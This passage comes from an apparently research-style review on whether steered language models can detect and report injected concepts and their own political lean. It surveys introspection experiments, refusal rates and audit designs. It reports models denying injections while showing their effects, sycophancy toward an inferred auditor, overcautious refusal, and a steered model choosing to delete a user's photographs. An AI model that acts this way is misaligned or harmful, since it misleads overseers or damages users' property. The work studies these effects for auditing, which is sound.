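The text would have to be neutral even on close reading. Tam notes that the tuned model's framing of diversity programmes changed subtly with steering. It mentioned "historical and systemic barriers" facing marginalised groups under the progressive feature, and respect for the differences of all employees under the anti-Biden feature. A careful reader might guess the direction of steering from those phrases. The experimenter could have another model predict the direction from the answers, and keep only the doses at which its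 predictions are no better than chance.

Steering could still pull the label directly. If a model gives balanced answers but describes itself as conservative, the label is wrong about its political lean, though it may be right about the push on its activations. If the model says it leans neither way, it has described its answers correctly. This condition can therefore test whether a model detects a shift in its internal score, but not whether it can identify its political lean.

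### When a model says it has no politics

A chat model asked about its politics will most likely reply that it has no political views. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* reports this reply from ChatGPT. If a steered model gives the same reply, it might have no political state to report, it might have one that it cannot detect, or it might detect one and still give the answer it was trained to give.

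Recent AI systems differ widely in how often they decline to give a political opinion. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, had scripted users reveal their politics to six systems, ask whether abortion should be legal, and press twice for a direct answer. A reply counted as a refusal if the system gave no view of its own, even if it explained both sides. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 7% of the time, and the other five refused between 76% and 100% of the time. When users revealed a preference about pineapple on pizza, all six systems mostly took a position and tended to agree with the user, so they can evidently express opinions but withhold them on some subjects.

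A model that refuses to answer can still have a political lean. Google's Gemma 4 refused in all 900 of its answers about abortion, but earlier in the same conversations its replies to strongly liberal users had leaned towards legal abortion, averaging 6.0, 6.5 and then 7.0 on a scale where 5 is neutral. DeepSeek's system refused 76% of the time, and its remaining answers averaged 0.1 for strongly conservative users and 8.2 for strongly liberal ones. If Timoneda had scored refusals as 5, DeepSeek would have looked moderate. Steering experiments also need to count refusals separately. If leftward and rightward vectors reduce refusals equally, the drop reflects a weaker general tendency to refuse and is not evidence for or against self-knowledge.

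The base model has not been trained to be neutral, but it tends to adopt the voice of whatever text it is continuing, so its self-description could be an imitation.

### Forcing a choice

An experimenter can instead tell the model to answer with one of two words, which often works. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, with the instruction "Only give one choice", only 0.3–1.8% of English answers were unusable. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time when Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked it for a bare yes or no on Swiss referenda.

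Forcing a model to answer may also produce a preference that it would not otherwise state. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", they chose one of those answers for 48–100% of stated preferences. Tam similarly argues that a political questionnaire cannot distinguish a left-leaning model from one whose default answers happen to count as left-wing. Barmettler found that 66 models leaned left on a Swiss election questionnaire, but on 48 real referenda the leading models tended to side with centrist parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes on the referenda.

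Some answers reflect a habit of answering a certain way rather than a political view. On those referenda, xAI's Grok voted no on 91% of progressive proposals and 94% of conservative ones. If most of the proposals had been progressive, Grok would have looked conservative. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) addresses a related problem by rearranging the answer options so that a model following a fixed format rule scores no better than chance. An experimenter testing self-description could ask both "Are you a conservative?" and "Are you a liberal?", since a general tendency to say yes would make a yes more likely on both questions.

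A forced answer can also depend on who the model thinks is asking. Six models in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) moved to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican, and those that had leaned furthest left tended to move most. A vector that made the model treat its user as conservative could have the same effect. Swapping politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", also reversed the side that open-weight models took in 16.9% of matched pairs in *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026). The self-description question should therefore have the same wording at every dose.

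### Reading the probabilities

The experimenter can also ignore the written answer and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two labels as its next word:

m = log P(conservative) − log P(liberal)

Suppose an unsteered model gives "liberal" a probability of 2% and "conservative" 1%, with nearly all the rest on words that begin a refusal. Steering changes these probabilities to 1% and 2.5%. The model still refuses, but m has risen by about 1.6 because the odds of "conservative" against "liberal" are five times as high.

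Such a shift may have little to do with what the model would write. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable first token with the full written answer on public-opinion questions. The two disagreed in up to 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and in as few as 13% for the largest. Refusals caused many, but not all, of the mismatches. The first token was also easy to sway. When the instructions included an example ending in "Answer: C", the largest model's first token was C about 85% of the time.

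This method gets around refusals best, but it is also the most exposed to direct pull, which acts on the same probabilities the method uses. Any direct effect of the vector on the two label words changes m, whether or not the model has processed the question about itself. Using the letters A and B for the two labels, and swapping them in half the trials, removes that effect, but the model could still favour whichever letter stands beside the word "conservative".

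Before relying on any of these methods, the experimenter should check that the question can reveal a lean. One way is to instruct the unsteered model to hold conservative views on policy, confirm that its answers have moved right, and then ask how it would describe its politics. If the answer is still that it has none, the same answer under steering is no evidence about whether the model can detect the vector.

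## Asking a model whether a thought was injected

In a first experiment, Lindsey asked models whether they noticed an injected thought and, if they did, what it was about. Other researchers have since run versions of the experiment on more than a dozen open-weight models. Some large models seem able to detect that something has changed. There is much weaker evidence that they know what has changed, and a political self-description depends on knowing what has changed.

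### The injected-thought experiment

Lindsey first published the results in October 2025, after testing nine of Anthropic's Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. The vectors came from 50 randomly chosen words, such as "dust", "poetry" and "algorithms". For each one, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about {word}", recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words:

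v_word = h_word − mean(h_other words)

The subtraction removes what all such prompts have in common and leaves a direction for the word itself.

In the test, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its neural activity and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model replies. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the replies. A reply counts as a success if it is coherent, reports an injected thought before using the word for it, and identifies the thought correctly.

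Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best setting, a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and a dose of 2 or 4. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one. The true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%, but that is far below 20%, and a model that raised a false alarm would rarely guess the right word.

The model failed most trials. At low injection strengths, it usually reported nothing unusual. At high strengths, the concept took over the reply, so that injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes the model denied the injection while showing its effects: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." A politically steered model could likewise deny having any politics while writing a partisan paragraph.

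The model's performance also depended on the kind of vector. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition". Random vectors had to be larger before the model detected any of them, and even then it reported only 9 in 100. Reversing the sign of a concept vector had little effect on how often the model detected it, but the thoughts it then reported, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern.

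### What the timing rules out

When Lindsey injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 began its reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought!" and mentioned constellations afterwards. The model had not yet written anything from which it could infer the injection, so the information must have reached the word "yes" through the activations. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" in a later layer, the model first denied any injected thought, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", broke off, and then reported a thought about amphitheaters. In that case it could have inferred the injection from its own words, and the grading rules exclude such replies.

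In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters which of ten tokens had been altered, with "none" as an option. They scored only the probabilities for the first token of the answer, so the models had no written reply of their own to consult. In runs with an injection, they then replaced the outputs of 32 attention heads with those from a run without an injection. The models answered "none" more often, which shows that their reports depended on an internal path through those heads.

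The timing argument is stronger for detecting an injected thought than for naming it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured how far into a reply the model named a concept. In Qwen3 235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, wrong guesses came after about 12 words and correct ones after about 15 to 43, depending on the layer. By the time it guessed correctly, the model had written a sentence or two under steering, which could have contained hints about the concept.

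An early "yes" shows that the model did not get the answer by reading its own output. But the vector acts on the first word of the reply as much as on any later one, so the injection could still have produced the "yes" directly, as a side effect.

### Causal bypassing and the motive to say "yes"

When a model correctly reports an injected "ocean", this may be causal bypassing, because the vector could simply have made that word more likely. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) credits Morris and Plunkett with formalising this concern. Morris and Plunkett considered detection, in which the model says whether a thought was injected, the strongest existing test against it, because a vector for "ocean" has no direct connection with the idea of an injection and so no obvious way of making the answer "yes" more likely.

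The model may also answer "yes" for a less obvious reason. The question invites it to name a concept only if it answers "yes". Someone thinking about sailing who is asked "Do you have a hobby, and if so, what is it?" may answer "yes" mainly so that he can talk about sailing. Language models can plan ahead in a similar way, so a vector that inclines a model to mention the ocean might lead it to say "yes" first. The model would then be claiming to detect a thought only as a way to get to the word, without having recognised anything about its own state.

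Lindsey tested this by adding an instruction to the prompt that the model should talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so either answer gave it a chance to mention the ocean. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, close to the original 20%. That is only nine successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 10% and 31%, and the result doesn't rule out a substantial drop.

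Macar and colleagues tried the same variant on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B. They also tried one that rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept, so neither answer gave the model an opportunity to bring up the word. In these variants, the models still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms. A tendency to mention the concept therefore cannot explain most of the detections. It might still explain some, and it could matter more for vectors that push a whole style of writing, as partisan ones do.

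### A general push toward "yes"

An injection could also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything, or less confident in the "no" it would otherwise give. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". Opus 4.1 did not answer "yes" more often.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* found the general shift toward "yes" in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Tam also steered. The answer to the control questions was obviously no; one asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and dose, the injection raised the logit of "yes" (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) relative to that of "no" almost equally on the injection question and the controls. The two sets of increases had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by an average of −0.006 logits,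 which is indistinguishable from zero.

Size may explain the disagreement, as *Introspection Fine-Tuning* suggests, but the two controls also measured different things. Suppose an injection raises "yes" over "no" by 4 logits on every question. On a factual question where the difference starts at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from about 0.005% to 0.25%, and the model keeps answering "no". On the injection question, where the difference might start at −2, the same increase raises the probability from 12% to 88%. Counting answers would suggest that the model detected the injection and had no bias toward "yes", although the increase in logits was the same on both questions. Lindsey counted answers, so that control rules out only a bias large enough to change a firm "no" to "yes".

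Lederman and Mahowald used control questions that were closer to the real one. With the same "half of the trials" framing, they asked Qwen3 235B whether it had hands it could feel. At one of the best settings for detection, the steered model said yes 29% of the time. It also said yes in 16.3% of its coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, though it always said no to this question without steering. They also showed the model a conversation with a different model and asked whether that other model had received an injection. At many layers, the steered model said yes about as often as it did when asked about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model.

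At some layers, however, reports about the model itself were clearly more common than on any of these controls, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that part of the effect is real. They also examined replies in which the two models they tested, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in unsteered runs, but it fell again in later layers. On factual questions, the injection lowered that ratio, which is hard to explain as a general push toward "yes". The results also suggest that the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models behave quite differently.

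### Detecting without naming

Lederman and Mahowald injected vectors for 821 words into Qwen and Llama. The words included "politics", "government" and "liberty", but none of the vectors represented a political lean. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama at any layer. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but with only 30 of these on Qwen and 50 on Llama, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

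When Qwen named the wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect an anomaly without knowing its content and then guess a common, concrete word. Part of this inference is weaker than it looks because the grader accepted any related concept as correct, such as "weather" for "lightning". The wrong guesses were therefore bound to be unrelated to the injection. But the models rarely got the concept right even with this generous grading, which supports the conclusion.

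Showing the model the injected word also improved naming more than detection. In the original prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok". When Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok" with the injected word, so that the model appeared to have written, for example, "Bread" for no reason, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. The model probably got the extra correct answers from the visible word. Ending the injection before the reply barely affected detection but sharply reduced mentions of the right word at later layers.

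A model can name an injected concept without having detected anything. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic study of Claude models, the researchers began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, then let it fill in the word. Without any injection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named "elephant", a word already prominent in its activations while it read the question. When the researchers injected "lightning" during the question, it named lightning. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) used a similar opening with two other models. The injected word was the most likely next token for 49 of 101 words in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron. Because the researchers supplied the claim of detection in both studies, these results only test whether a model can name the injected word.

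The Anthropic study also found that naming an injected concept depended mostly on a small part of the concept vector. It split each vector into directions that dispose the model to say particular words and a remainder. The word-related part made up only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but injecting it alone produced a correct report nearly as often as injecting a pure direction for the word. Injecting the remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength. If this holds for politics, one vector could shift a model's policy answers, mainly through the remainder, without changing its self-description, while another could change the self-description through the word-related part with little effect on the answers.

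However, a model's ability to detect a vector can depend on what the vector represents, even if the model cannot report what that is. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detected the vector for "trees" 97% of the time and never detected the one for "monuments."

### How post-training changes the answer

Gemma 3 27B answers "no" by default, and Macar and colleagues traced how an injection overcomes this. Certain features in the later layers, which they call gates, are most active without steering and push the model toward "no". An injection activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which reduce the gates' activity. When the researchers reset the gates to their unsteered values but left the injection in place, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they also supplied an affirmative opening for the model's answer, it still named the concept in 46.2% of trials, compared with 57.7%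 before the reset. Detection and naming therefore rely on largely different parts of the network.

Removing the features that pushed most strongly toward "yes" made no meaningful difference, so the injection seems to work by weakening a "no" rather than strengthening a "yes". Bias is still possible, because many of the gates respond to negative answers in general. A vector that weakens them could also make the model less firm about other denials, including "I have no political views".

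Macar and colleagues looked for the origin of this default in the training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish its intermediate versions. The base model and the version trained to imitate good replies often claimed to detect thoughts when none had been injected. The model first distinguished reliably between trials with and without an injected thought after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Repeating that training on the imitation-trained version gave a detection rate 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. When the preferred and rejected replies were shuffled, the gap was only 0.6 points. Training on pairs from any one subject area produced some of the effect, so the pairs did not have to concern introspection.

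Preference training may mainly teach a model when to answer "no". In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of the base version of OLMo 3 32B on one of nine sentences and asked it which one. It chose correctly 89.6% of the time. This does not contradict Macar and colleagues, because the injection was four times as large as a typical activation and the question was different. It shows that a base model can use traces of an injection before it has learned to answer cautiously about itself.

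Training can also make a model too cautious. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma, detection at a dose of 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The rate at which the model both detected the thought and named it correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. A chat model that declines to describe its politics might also say more without its refusal direction. But it might start claiming a political side even when it hasn't been steered, so an experimenter would have to test the unsteered model too.

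### Repeats on newer and smaller models

The most informative repeat on recent models comes from Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, who tested six models that process both images and text, including two from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. Each model looked at a plain grey image and reported what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was. As a control, the researchers injected the same vectors but asked only for the main object in the image and the first word that came to mind. This shows how often the vector produces its own word when nobody mentions injected thoughts. Three of the models gave these results:

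| Model | Reports an injection | Reports it and names the exact word | Gives the word as "first to come to mind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |

Gemma reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one, and random vectors of the same relative size never led it to report one. Its 31.3% naming rate is the best evidence so far that a correct name can reflect more than the vector making that word more likely. It may not rule out that explanation entirely, since the injected word could be more likely to appear in a space labelled "thought" than in response to a request for the first word that comes to mind. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model detected more injections than Gemma but almost never named them. The newer Qwen3.5 model did worse than Gemma at both detecting and naming injections.

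Even Gemma's low false-alarm rate depended on the prompt's wording. With a paraphrased prompt and pictures of ordinary objects, it reported an injected thought 93% of the time when none had been injected, giving associations such as "temptation" for an apple.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found no detection in eight open-weight models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered each model's activations while it worked on an ordinary benchmark question, then asked it whether anything had changed. The answers separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. The activations did contain the information, since a linear probe identified the alterations with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence in that answer was lower on altered runs and separated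 them from unaltered runs with an AUC of 0.647.

Kim et al. and Tam steered models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and yes-or-no detection has mostly failed in models of that size. A political experiment that aims for a reasonable chance of finding detection should start with Gemma 3 27B or a larger model, even though this means building and validating a new political vector.

### What a political vector would reveal

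A steered model that answers "I am conservative" has named the content of the vector, which is the part of a report that the vector can most easily produce by itself. Guessing is also much easier than in the original experiment. A model that picked one of Lederman and Mahowald's 821 words at random would be right about once in 821 trials, whereas one that has to choose between "liberal" and "conservative" will be right half the time by chance, and almost always if the vector raises the probability of the matching word enough.

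A report that something has changed is better protected, but it does not show whether or how the model's political lean changed. Macar and colleagues paired concepts that Gemma usually detected, injected the difference between the two concepts in each pair, and then injected the reverse. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered detection. A model could also answer "yes" to both a liberal-minus-conservative vector and its reverse. It might even be reacting to the vector's tone rather than its political content. In the same study, one direction that triggered detection ran from casual to formal language, and Tam found formal style among the features in the partisan direction.

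Researchers also disagree about whether such a report would count as introspection. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly is enough if the report depends on the internal change, does not come from the output, and is not a direct translation of the change into an answer. Singh and colleagues think this could still be a mere reaction to something irregular, which they test by comparing altered activations with odd prompts. The dispute matters less to an auditor than the fact that, on either view, "something was altered" does not show which way the model leans.

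Two of the controls above would make the political label more informative. Following Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, an experimenter could ask the steered model which of the words "liberal" and "conservative" comes to mind first, without mentioning its views. Following Lederman and Mahowald, the experimenter could also ask about the politics of another assistant whose answers the model has not seen. Suppose that rightward steering makes the model choose "conservative" 70% of the time in the word test, 68% for the other assistant and 71% for itself. Its self-description would then show almost nothing beyond the vector's general effect on word choice. If the figures were 55%, 52% and 85%, that general effect could not explain the 85%, and the experimenter would have a reason to investigate whether the model's own lean affects how it describes itself.

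## Asking about the source, position and strength of the steering

An experimenter can also ask a steered model questions whose answers are not suggested by the vector's content. A vector built from conservative text may well make the model more likely to say "conservative", but there is no obvious reason for it to make "sentence 6" more likely than "sentence 3", or "low" more likely than "high". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* adopted tests of this kind because a model cannot pass them just by becoming more likely to say "yes". Models have done fairly well at identifying which part of a text an injection affected and how strong it was, but badly at identifying whether a disturbance came from an injection. These answers do not reveal a political lean, but the same methods can be adapted to questions that would.

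### Injected or prompted?

In Lindsey's experiment, each trial contained either an injected thought or nothing unusual, so a model could do well by noticing that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they used the prompt to push the model toward a concept and left its activations unchanged. The user's message in these trials began with about twenty sentences such as "You are obsessed with X", where X was one of 32 concepts, including "democracy", "justice" and "sushi".

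In the two-way version, the model had to say whether the researcher had injected a thought. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected a fair share of real injections and raised few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they also called prompted trials injections. Three other models gave these results, each at the layer and dose where it detected injections most accurately:

| Model | Reports an injection when nothing happened | When a vector was injected | When the prompt did the pushing |
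|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often in trials with a strange prompt as in trials with a real injection, possibly because it interpreted "injected thought" to include strange instructions. The three-way version removes that ambiguity by describing all three kinds of trial and asking the model to choose among them. On this version, Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

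The result depends somewhat on wording. With another version of the three-way prompt, Llama 3.1 70B answered "injection" on 40.2% of injected trials and "prompt manipulation" on 37.6%. On prompted trials, the figures were 17.3% and 27.7%. Among answers reporting either kind of manipulation, "injection" made up 52% on injected trials and 38% on prompted trials, so the answer gave a little information about the source, but not enough to rely on.

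Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity, and that there is no evidence that they track interventions on activations in particular. They also acknowledge that a real internal monitor might represent the content of a state without representing its source. A model that fails the source question could therefore still have a monitor that represents its political lean.

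In the reworded version, Llama 3.1 70B answered on 55% of the prompted trials that nothing had happened, even though the twenty sentences were in the prompt. It could have got those trials right by reading the prompt, without any access to its activations, so some of its failures may reflect a poor grasp of the task.

### Having access to a state and representing it

One of Singh and colleagues' two requirements for introspection is privileged access to information that is not in the input. Injection experiments meet this requirement when they change only the activations and not the text.

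In other experiments, a model can appear to know its internal states when it is only judging the input text. In one design, Llama models saw sentences labelled according to the models' own activations and then predicted the labels of new sentences. They did well, but Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did at least as well using only the representations of the input words, before any layer had processed them. When they based the labels on an arbitrary direction with no connection to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label. By Song and colleagues' definition, a model does not introspect if an outside process can match its accuracy with this little computation. A model asked to predict its own partisan score for a congressional tweet could likewise succeed by judging the tweet's politics.

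The other requirement is second-order representation, in which one state inside the model is about another. Singh and colleagues compare it to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also get descriptions of those values and act on them. A report that merely depends on the model's activations may come from ordinary processing.

They suggest several kinds of evidence for a representation of "my processing is abnormal". It should respond to different kinds of abnormality, and the rest of the model should use it, for example to express less confidence. It should also be separable from whatever cue sets it off. If a detector seems to respond to unusually large activations, researchers can test it on large unaltered activations and on alterations that don't change the size. For politics, an experimenter could ask a steered model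 for a neutral summary and check whether the internal signal that drives its self-description also helps it correct for its lean.

### Which item was altered?

When Zou and colleagues asked models which of ten words carried an injection, the average accuracy across six ways of labelling the positions was 54% for Qwen3 4B, 44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 66% for Gemma 3 12B, where random guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. The table shows the results when the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order:

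| Model | Finds an injected concept | Finds a random vector of the same size | Says "none" when nothing was altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3% | 0.8% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 6.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 0.0% | 93.3% |

Zou and colleagues take the models' failure on random vectors as evidence against a generic anomaly detector, which should react to any large disturbance. The comparison somewhat favors the concept vectors, because they selected the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials but did not select among the random vectors. A detector that reacts to many but not all kinds of disturbance could also produce this pattern. They also replaced a word in the list with the concept word and injected nothing. The models named that position only 1–11% of the time, so an out-of-place word was not enough to trigger a report, though it is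 a much milder disturbance than twenty sentences about an obsession.

The study also traced how the answer forms. The 32 attention heads that affect whether the model reports an injection, called gate heads, are in the middle layers. Resetting them to their unaltered outputs raised the share of "none" answers on injected trials from 24–38% to 61–82%. One or two "router" heads in a later layer mainly affect which position the model reports. In a further test, the researchers set the gate heads to their outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads to their outputs from an injection at another. The models named the position matching the router heads in 38–40% of trials and the one matching the gate heads in 3–5%.

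The models therefore don't translate the vector directly into a number. Even when the router heads carried information about the position, the models mostly answered "none" if the gate heads had their unaltered outputs. Zou and colleagues see this as indirect support for a metacognitive reading. But a fire-alarm panel is organised similarly, with one circuit that controls whether the alarm sounds and another that shows the zone, and nobody would say the panel represents its own states.

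A political version could apply a leftward vector to one of ten neutral sentences and a rightward vector to another, then ask the model which sentence carries the conservative thought. The correct answer would depend on the vectors' political content, and there is no reason to expect either vector to bias the model toward a particular sentence number. Success would not show that the model knows its own lean, because it might find the sentence the same way it would find an openly conservative sentence in a list, and its own answers on policy might not have changed.

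The size and location of the injections would also need attention. Zou and colleagues used vectors three to six times as long as the activations they altered, and added them in the first few layers. Tam's partisan vectors were far shorter than the activations and were added near the middle of the network.

### How strong was the push?

Llama 3.1 8B can often tell which of two injections is stronger if they are made in its first few layers. Researchers injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which sentence had the stronger thought. It chose correctly up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but did no better than chance when the injections were in later layers. The model seems to need many further layers to turn an injection into an answer about it, and those layers also gradually weaken the injection's effect. A partisan vector added at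 layer 18 of 32 might therefore change what this model writes but come too late for the model to report the vector's strength.

Larger models can learn a strength scale from examples. In experiments on five open-weight models, researchers injected a concept at low, medium or high strength while the model read a short message, and each example paired the message with the matching label. They did not steer the model while it replied, and *Latent Introspection* (2026) also limits steering in this way. After enough examples, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B labelled new injections almost perfectly and placed strengths they had not seen before sensibly on the scale. Qwen3 8B did less well, and two Olmo models did worst.

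Strength has no political direction, so a strong push to the left and a strong push to the right should both count as "high". The same researchers used a task in which the right answer depends on the injected concept. The model had to add two numbers and double the result if it detected a particular emotion, ignoring any other injected concept. A vector for anger may make the model produce angry words, but there is no obvious reason it would make the model double a sum. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B did best, although Gemma did much better with anger, joy, sadness and love than with fear or disgust. A political version could tell the model to double the sum when it detects a conservative thought, use a liberal vector as the distractor, and reverse the rule in half the trials.

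Success after labelled examples shows that a model can use the information, much as a probe can, but not that it would report it without them. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a large gap between the two. Ferrara steered three models along a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Under this steering, Qwen2.5 32B chose to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in 80–83% of trials, compared with 16–29% under a sadness vector. Just before the model reported its state, a probe could tell pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy. Yet even when the steering stayed on during the question and answer, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials at about the dose that had produced such behaviour in earlier work. After a small amount of extra training, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models reported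 the condition correctly on every new task.

At higher steering strengths, the models sometimes named pain when describing themselves, but they named it about as often when judging a neutral passage by someone else. For sadness and fear, the models named the emotion more often when describing themselves in 6 of 20 comparisons, by 2 to 30 percentage points. This is some but inconsistent evidence that the steering affects self-reports specifically.

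### A persona and a vector with the same lean

The obvious political counterpart to Singh and colleagues' prompted trials is a prompt that gives the model conservative views. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) offer realistic examples in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*. They wrote twelve personas of 70 to 250 words, covering economic and social views at three intensities and addressed to the model in phrases such as "You believe". They tested the personas on seven commercial models with a 70-item questionnaire. On scales from 0 to 100, the most extreme economic-right persona moved the models' positions by an average of 52 points. In a check on DeepSeek's model, a neutral persona of similar length moved its position by only 4 points, while the four most extreme political personas moved it by an average of 38.

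A more extreme persona can have a weaker effect. Five of the seven models took less left-wing economic positions under the most extreme left-wing persona than under the middle one. Personas can also change views they never mention. When Bućan and colleagues wrote a persona that combined authoritarian government with right-wing economics, every model also moved into the traditional half of the scale for social views. A persona and a vector could therefore produce the same average lean through different answers.

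Suppose an experimenter scores Gemma 3 27B's answers to 60 policy questions from −2 (left) to 2 (right), and the unsteered average is −0.5. A moderate conservative persona in the prompt raises the average to 0.4. The experimenter then looks for a strength of a conservative steering vector that also gives 0.4, with a similar pattern across individual questions and similar numbers of neutral answers and refusals. The persona should describe policy views without using the word "conservative", because the model could copy it. On the vector trials, the prompt should contain a neutral persona of the same length.

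The experimenter can then ask the model which way its views lean. The correct answer is the same in both conditions because the policy answers lean equally far right. If the model answers "right" in 40% of persona trials and 95% of vector trials, the lean cannot explain the difference, and a likely cause is that the vector directly makes the answer "right" more probable. Equal rates would be encouraging but not conclusive, since the model might infer its lean from the persona in one condition while the vector directly makes the same answer more probable in the other.

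The experimenter can also ask whether an instruction, an injection or neither has shaped the model's views. The correct answer is "instruction" on persona trials and "injection" on vector trials. A model that answers "injection" equally often in both conditions cannot identify the source, though it may still describe its lean correctly. A model that gives that answer more often on vector trials may only be detecting a disturbance. Ferrara's random vectors suggest a way to check this. He scaled them to change the model's next-word predictions as much as the pain vector did, to within 3%. The experimenter could add a random vector, scaled in the same way, to the persona trials. Both conditions would then include an injection, and the model would have to identify which influence had moved its politics.

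The question about the source should come before the model answers any policy questions. Otherwise it could see that its answers lean right despite a neutral persona, rule out the instruction as the source, and infer an injection. Any reader of the transcript could make the same inference.

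## Steering that stops before the model answers

In Lindsey's experiment the vector stayed on while the model replied, so it could influence the reply directly. An experimenter can avoid this by switching the vector off before asking the question. If the answer still depends on the vector, the information must have come from what the model stored while the vector was on.

### What the model stores

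A language model does not reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. At each layer it computes a key and a value for every token, which are two further lists of numbers, and keeps them in a store called the KV cache. When an attention head processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys, turns the matches into weights a that add up to 1, and adds up the stored values in those proportions:

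output = Σⱼ aⱼVⱼ, with Vⱼ = Whⱼ

Here hⱼ is the activation vector of earlier token j, and W is a matrix the model learned in training. If an experimenter added αv to hⱼ, the stored value contains an extra αWv (ignoring rescaling). This term remains after steering stops, and later tokens receive it in proportion to aⱼ. Steering also changes the key, which can alter how much attention token j receives.

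Stopping the steering therefore removes the direct push on the answer but may leave a weaker, indirect one. If the stored values are biased toward the word "conservative", attention can carry some of that bias to the final token. The model in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment named the injected concept less often without the direct push, so that push evidently matters. Having the model answer with a letter or number, with the options in random order, largely avoids the indirect push as well.

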